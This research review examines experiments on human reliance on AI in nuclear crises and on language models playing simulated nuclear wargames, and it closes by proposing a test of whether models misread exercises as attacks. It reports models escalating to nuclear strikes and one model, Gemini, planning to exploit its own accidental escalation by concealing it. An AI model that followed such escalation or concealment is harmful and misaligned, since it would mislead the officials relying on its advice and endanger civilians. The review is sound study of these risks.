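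In the nine-country study, people were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. Plausible mistakes could also be missed more often when fewer people check the output. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to do targeting work that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

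People are more likely to distrust AI if they have little experience of it, have seen it fail, or are confident of their own ability. Participants with a perfect practice score changed their answers on the AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every practice picture wrong. Relying less on the AI is reasonable when the confidence is justified, as it was here, but a head of government who has survived several crises may feel just as confident with much less reason.

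The cadets paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and about equally often for AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of good judgement. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on a machine's test record can be misled in the same way if the tests did not resemble the crisis he is in.

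Which of the two errors is worse depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose an officer identifies 77 percent of aircraft correctly, an AI identifies 95 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 26 times in 100, and an officer who always trusted himself would be wrong in about 22 of those cases. In nuclear warning, however, nearly every alarm will be false. An officer who dismisses them all will be right almost every time, but he would also dismiss a warning of a real attack.

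### Threats carried out by a machine

A government might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an adversary. The argument comes from Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to a contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, because fear of the consequences would not stop the computer from launching.

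Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this on 800 members of the British public, then on about 1,060 more, and finally on 117 members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public saw one version, while the MPs saw both.

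In the first study, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the threat was automated. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line in that case, compared with 11 percent when he kept control. For the second study, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would have the final say. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

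The MPs reacted differently. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent under either explicit threat, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely under the automated one. But support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought a computer gave them a better excuse for backing down. Someone who had recorded only the MPs' choices might have concluded that automation had changed what they believed about Russia, although their average estimate of the danger was about the same.

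The study does measure beliefs about an adversary. Most of the public thought that Russia would probably carry out an explicit threat, while the average MP thought it probably would not. These beliefs conflict, but the study cannot show which is mistaken because the invasion is imaginary.

Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, since it could announce such a system and secretly keep a way to stop it. Its adversary might wrongly think it was bluffing, act anyway, and trigger a launch that nobody could cancel. The system could also launch because of a sensor error, even if NATO had done nothing. An advantage of nine percentage points among MPs would not justify those risks.

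### Teams that suspected their command networks

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half the players had at least fifteen years' professional experience, and 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

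The researchers assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command network and block its launches. Others learned that the enemy could do this to them, some learned both, and the rest learned neither. Many specialists had expected that a government in danger of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to use them early.

The teams did not behave that way. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. All the teams that used them could hack the enemy. Of the teams that could hack and were not vulnerable themselves, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that could hack but were also vulnerable. None of the teams that were only vulnerable used nuclear weapons, and these teams were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario.

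Only about eight of the roughly 95 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and the gap between 21 and 11 percent comes down to about two teams. The main result is harder to attribute to chance. If nuclear use had been unrelated to the ability to hack the enemy, the probability that all eight teams came from the 49 or so with that ability would have been about 0.4 percent.

Schneider and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that overconfidence in a cyberweapon is more dangerous than fear of one. The briefing told players that their attack had "a high probability of success", so a team that believed this was believing its briefing, and no outcome in the game could prove it wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they made the weapon unrealistically powerful. The game shows that a team that thinks it can disarm the enemy tends to act more aggressively,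 as Schelling's arithmetic of first strikes would predict.

The restraint of the vulnerable teams is also not very reassuring. Some players said they had not used nuclear weapons because they doubted the weapons would work. Other teams dealt with the problem by handing the launch decision to junior commanders or to an automatic system. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if there had been no nuclear attack. Under that order, a commander who mistook a breakdown for hacking could have started a nuclear war.

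This game measured escalation but not misperception, because the neighbouring country had no player and therefore no real intentions for the teams to misjudge. Two RAND reports have similar limits. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board game to test how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in small battles. Such a game can show whether a machine fights well, but not how an opposing government would interpret its movements. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues called for further wargames at the operational and strategic levels, where misinterpreting a machine's movements would matter more.

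### From volunteers to leaders

Random assignment makes experiments good at comparing conditions. If two groups differ only in the threat they read about, a large enough difference in their answers probably comes from the threat. But the percentages are a poor guide to a real crisis. They don't show, for example, that a cabinet able to hack its enemy would use nuclear weapons one time in five.

Whether ordinary people can stand in for leaders depends on the task. Junior personnel identify aircraft, so Horowitz and Kahn could reasonably argue that members of the public were suitable participants for their experiment. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by Joshua Kertzer that compared 162 experimental effects in elites and the public and found that more than 98 percent pointed in the same direction. But other researchers have found unusually large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions,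 and the MPs' answers fit that pattern.

Studies of experts have limits too. The MPs answered a questionnaire, and *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security specialists who played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how to use it. Officers' survey answers about AI may be a poor guide to how they would act with ten seconds to decide.

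Wargames come closer to a crisis because players argue with one another for hours. Schelling recalled that participants began to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real", though they knew they would go home afterwards. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over their survey and earned a tiny amount of course credit, whereas the officers on B-59 were exhausted, overheated and cut off from Moscow. These experiments cannot show whether fear is more likely to make a leader check a machine's warning more carefully than any volunteer would, or to make him grateful for a clear answer.

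Researchers could, however, test misperception more directly. One team might secretly decide whether its military exercise was genuine or cover for an attack, while a second team judged its intentions from a stream of reports. Some of the judging teams would get an AI summary of the reports, and others would get only the originals. Because the researchers would know what the first team had decided, they could see whether the summary made the second team's beliefs more accurate, and record separately whether the second team put its forces on alert.

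## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

A researcher can put a language model in charge of an imaginary country, start a crisis and record what the model does. Such experiments are easy enough to repeat hundreds of times, and several have had alarming results. But most measure escalation, and few compare what a model believed about its opponent with what was true, so they are less useful for studying misperception.

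### The first studies

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models govern eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the game, a single model played all eight countries in each run, and each country had its own history and objectives. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2, for a step such as opening peace talks, to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and started the game from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

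The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when this would happen. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4, escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. RLHF may make models more restrained, but one model without it is weak evidence.

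In the same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with security specialists in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models could be more aggressive than the specialists, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. But the simulation had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether specialists would be slower than models to use nuclear weapons.

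### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied nuclear crises in much more detail. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two imaginary countries resembled the superpowers of around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads and a young president who worried about looking weak. State Beta had a far larger army and an unpredictable premier who had risen from humble origins. A model trained on accounts of the period could easily have identified the two leaders as Kennedy and Khrushchev.

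Each turn, the model assessed the situation, its own judgement and how far it could trust the opponent. It predicted the opponent's next action, then signalled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides did this at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

The models chose from 30 actions that Payne described in words. He also gave each action a value, which the models did not see. Complete surrender was worth −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, and all-out conventional war 100. Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats ran from 125 to 350. A limited nuclear strike was worth 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. In general, the side that went further, by choosing the action with the higher value, gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

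### Wrong forecasts

Payne recorded each forecast alongside the opponent's action, so his games directly measure one kind of misperception, mistaken beliefs about what the other side will do next.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average tendency | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
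| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |

On average, GPT-5.2 expected too little aggression and Gemini too much. The sizes of their errors are harder to compare because the scale is uneven. At the bottom, 80 points separate a return to pre-crisis positions from a full-scale conventional assault, while near the top, more than 80 points separate threatening the enemy's cities from giving a final warning. GPT-5.2's average error also probably makes it look more perceptive than it was. About 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts came from a 40-turn game against a copy of itself, which was very easy to predict because neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

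The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had usually done less than it threatened, and Gemini used this pattern to forecast an all-out conventional war, worth 100 points. GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, worth 725. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. False alarms had a similar effect before Pearl Harbor.

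GPT-5.2 made an error that looks like mirror-imaging. Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor control over escalation. Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately and that GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced, could not conceive of such a strategy. This explanation fits, but it relies on the reasons the models wrote down. Payne had them write their assessments before choosing, so that the text could not simply justify a choice already made, but the written reasons may still not be what produced the choice.

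### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached 450 in one of its five open-ended games, counting the one against itself, and in all eight games with a deadline. If the type of game had made no difference, the chance of a split this uneven would have been about 0.7 percent.

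In a contest over mineral deposits, for example, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude, by contrast, did worse with a deadline, winning two contests out of six compared with six out of six without one. Its behaviour hardly changed, however. The average value of its actions rose from 187 to 198, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Claude seems to have lost mainly because its opponents became more dangerous.

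Deadlines may not be the whole cause. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, intelligence agencies warned of an imminent nuclear attack. Another described an enemy that meant to overthrow the government and included the line "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them. The games also end differently from real crises, because a player who fires on the last turn wins before anyone can retaliate.

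No model chose any of the eight actions below zero, which ran from symbolic gestures to surrender. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. A player that chose a low value usually lost territory, and no action let the two sides commit to a trade like the one over Cuba and Turkey.

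The models also backed down more often than the scale shows. In about 650 choices, they chose "Return to Start Line", which sent all their forces back to pre-crisis positions, 45 times. Payne gave this action a value of 0, but gave −5 to "Minimal Concession", which meant symbolic gestures of restraint. The models saw only the descriptions, not the values, and returning all forces to pre-crisis positions was surely the larger concession as described.

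### What the 95 percent measures

People often summarise Payne's study by saying that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. His paper gives that figure, which represents 20 of the 21 games, for two different things. The first is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which could mean only announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The second is the share that "saw tactical nuclear use", by which he means that at least one side reached a value of 450 or more. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives the figure for nuclear signals as the share of games in which at least one side made them, but that happened in all 21.

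Even the figure for tactical use includes some threats. Threatening the enemy's cities scored 850 and a final warning 950, so a game could pass the 450 mark without a nuclear explosion. Payne mentions that a state made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, at most three of the 20 games that passed the mark did so through threats alone, and nuclear weapons still went off in at least 17 of the 21 games. Some of this use may have been accidental, because Payne's totals include the results of accidents.

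The figure also counts games rather than individual decisions. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or more that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent of all choices. So the models were not constantly firing nuclear weapons, but nearly every game lasted long enough for one of them to fire one or threaten a city.

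### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose an action worth 125 or more, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on whether the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be low, medium or high. The side that had the accident learned that it was unintended, while its opponent saw only the action. Washington was in the opponent's position in October 1962, when a Soviet battery shot down Rudolf Anderson without Moscow's permission.

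Accidents affected 46 turns and 18 of the 21 games. They also caused both of the full-scale nuclear attacks attributed to GPT-5.2. In one game it chose multiple tactical strikes (725), and an accident raised this by three steps to 1,000. In the other it chose a final warning (950), and an accident raised this by one step. Payne writes in four footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose Strategic Nuclear War", but his main text and several other footnotes give its actual choices and are more reliable on this point. Only Gemini deliberately chose a full-scale nuclear attack, and it did so once, though the tactical strikes GPT-5.2 chose were also nuclear.

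According to Payne, the models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 described it as an opponent with "a consistent escalation bias" whose signals were unreliable. Gemini took another of Claude's accidents as part of a pattern that proved Claude was willing to shatter international norms. Both models attributed an accident to the opponent's character. Jervis says governments do much the same when they see a rival as more deliberate than it is. Payne supports the point with quotations but does not count how often a model considered that an escalation might be accidental.

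Whether the opponents were unreasonable to suspect intent depends on how many of the surprises they saw were accidents. Payne's tables imply that models escalated at least 50 points beyond their signals about 100 times. Accidents affected 46 turns, so perhaps a third of these surprises were unintended, though the tables do not allow an exact figure. A model was therefore usually right to suspect intent when an opponent went beyond its signal, but it should also have considered an accident, especially if it had already had an accident itself.

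The models could have said publicly that an action was an accident, and their instructions prompted them to consider doing so, but none did. Gemini planned to exploit one of its accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think it more willing to take risks than it was. Silence was a sensible tactic in a game that rewarded looking dangerous. An admission would also have been hard to believe, like a reassurance sent over the hotline.

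### Changing the settings

If models escalate in such games, a government might be able to restrain them by changing their settings or instructions. Elbaum and Panter tested both in Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, starting from the neutral situation and running each version ten times. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. They then returned the temperature to 1 and told the model to write down its thoughts on how to de-escalate before acting. The score fell to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country in each run to zero.

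Giving the model a summary of research on escalation, about 50 words long, lowered the average score by only 8 percent. The summary included a warning that adversaries might misinterpret the model's actions. Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked far better.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that casual use of a model can exaggerate its tendency to escalate. But they tested only one model, and their escalation score does not measure whether restraint was appropriate. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate might do so even during a real invasion. They acknowledge that the game does not measure whether countries achieved their other objectives. If adding a sentence or two can halve escalation, careless wording might also double it.

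### The same question asked many times

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of long games. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by specialists, about half of them on escalation, and asked what a particular country should do. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 responses.

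The share of escalation responses in which a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses. These figures are much lower than Payne's partly because his count games rather than single responses, and each game had about 31 decisions across both sides. If every decision had an independent 10 percent chance of producing a nuclear threat or strike, about 96 percent of games would contain at least one. But a 2 percent chance of actual use per decision would produce it in fewer than half the games, so the models in his games probably used nuclear weapons more readily than those in the benchmark.

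The models' answers often changed between runs, so an official who asked a model for advice only once would not know whether it would give the same answer again. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model's recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others.

The recommendations also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of recommendations were for nuclear threats or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, 20 percent when it was Pakistan and about 10 percent when it was the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. This might reflect real differences in military doctrine, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. It might also reflect how people write about these countries. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline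 to call the difference bias, because they have no correct answers or human answers to compare the recommendations with. They asked the models for recommendations, not predictions, but a model with the same assumptions could make an intelligence assessment of North Korea more alarming before the analyst had entered any evidence.

Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects. These additions significantly increased nuclear recommendations in three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. In a separate check, models could reject every option and suggest their own. They did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended with a conditional offer of this kind, which a fixed list of options excludes.

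### English and Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, showed that even the language of a question can affect a model's advice. He had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. He told them that the leadership expected to win, that a nuclear launch would guarantee victory and that there would be no retaliation. He did not mention civilians or morality in the instructions. He ran each version 30 times.

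When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When the country would lose without a launch, it recommended one in 97 percent of English runs and 90 percent of Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also recommended a launch less often in Japanese when the country was winning, but five other models recommended one in most runs whatever the language.

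To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the question was in English, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons preserves more of the memory of their victims, and the model did use more moral language in Japanese. This is plausible, but he did not examine the training data, and another Claude model had translated the questions. Unexpectedly, adding the instruction to reason in English to the English question raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, a bigger change than between English and Japanese in the original test.

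Touchent's experiment does not test misperception, because the model is given exact information about what the opponent can do. It is better evidence that a model's restraint in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Payne found GPT-5.2 almost passive in open-ended games, but it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language that Touchent tried.

### Where the escalation comes from

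In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The researchers expected escalation but at first saw little. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, the researchers gave Red the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players escalated and used nuclear weapons.

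League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They admit that they had only a few runs of each version and cannot tell whether goals or free moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one fixed version of a model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu.

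Panda and Reddie blame the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and usually voice their doubts only in private meetings. The ExComm tapes are an exception, but they are a small part of the training text. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models on different texts, though Touchent's results give it some indirect support.

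Goals cannot be the only cause of the models' behavior, because models given identical instructions behave very differently. In Touchent's evenly matched scenario in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Training must account for much of that gap. But a goal such as winning territory may determine whether a model's tendencies show, and the games of Rivera, Payne and Touchent are alike in this respect. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba, but he also wanted to avoid killing Russians and to leave Khrushchev a way out. No points system in these games rewarded anything like those other two aims.

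The lack of comparable human players is a more serious gap. In the wargame that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran, 9 percent of the human teams used nuclear weapons in the more violent scenario. Payne's game had completely different rules, so comparing that figure with his 17 or more games out of 21 doesn't show how much more dangerous models are than people. People might also have used nuclear weapons in his game, which was played for territory, against a deadline and without real victims. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models reveal something about models but little about human crises. League and Dawson agree, but reply that models may soon help people make these decisions, so the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake.

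The results also go out of date quickly. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6, all in papers from 2026. Running one version many times measures its bias more precisely but does not remove that bias or keep the results current.

### A test with an exercise that might hide an attack

None of these studies tests whether a model can tell if a military exercise hides an attack. The closest is one of Payne's scenarios, in which both sides read that their intelligence agencies are highly confident the other is preparing a massive nuclear strike. Claude was sceptical at the start of one such game, noting that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and chose to return to its pre-crisis position. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini launched a full-scale nuclear attack on the fourth turn,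 writing that the window for pre-emption was closing. Gemini also wrote that its opponent had already used nuclear weapons and given three final warnings.

The scenario is a poor test of judgement. Both sides receive the same warning whatever the other intends, so there is no hidden fact for a model to get right or wrong. Both sides also read in the briefing that failing to strike first means "certain destruction", so a model that launches may be following its instructions rather than misreading its opponent.

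A proper test would hide from the model whether an attack was really coming. Researchers could write several thousand files of intelligence reports about an imaginary country's autumn manoeuvres. For each file, they would first decide at random whether the manoeuvres were genuine or cover for an attack, then add signs at rates they had fixed beforehand. Busy headquarters would be about equally common in both kinds of file, while warheads leaving storage would be much more common before an attack. Some reports would repeat earlier ones in new words, as rumours did in RYaN. A model would read each file in instalments, give the probability of an attack after each one, and only then recommend what to do.

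Because the researchers had chosen the rates, they could calculate the correct probability of an attack at every point. For example, if 5 percent of the files contain an attack, and warheads leave storage in 60 percent of attacks and 3 percent of genuine exercises, one reliable report of warheads moving should raise the probability of an attack from 5 to about 51 percent. If the next report copies the first, the probability should stay at 51 percent, and a model that answers 95 percent has counted the same evidence twice.

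The researchers would also compare the final answers with the truth. They could give an attack the value 1 and an exercise the value 0, then square the difference between that value and the model's probability, so lower scores would be better. A model that never raised an alarm would still score well, so the researchers would have to report results for the files that contained an attack separately. Recording the proposed action separately would show whether a model recommended escalation even when it judged the danger correctly.

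Researchers could then tell the model in some runs to look for signs of an attack, as the KGB told its officers, and in others ask only for an assessment. They could also translate the files into Russian or Chinese, or use the names of real countries. Human analysts would read a sample of the same files to provide the baseline that most existing studies lack.

The files should not resemble Able Archer too closely. A model has probably read that NATO did not attack in 1983 and might give the right answer from memory. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. To keep a model from relying on memory, researchers could disguise the setting and write some files in which a familiar exercise does turn into an attack.

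A more ambitious version of the exercise would have a second model play the other side. If the first model put its forces on alert, the second would see signs of this and have to judge whether they meant caution or preparation for a first strike. Researchers could then see whether the kind of mutual fear that Schelling described developed even when both models judged an uncertain situation fairly accurately. They could also include accidents, as Payne did, and ask each model how likely it was that a surprising move had been unintended.

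Even a model that did well would have shown only that it could weigh signs correctly when researchers set how often each one appears, and nobody knows those rates in a real crisis.
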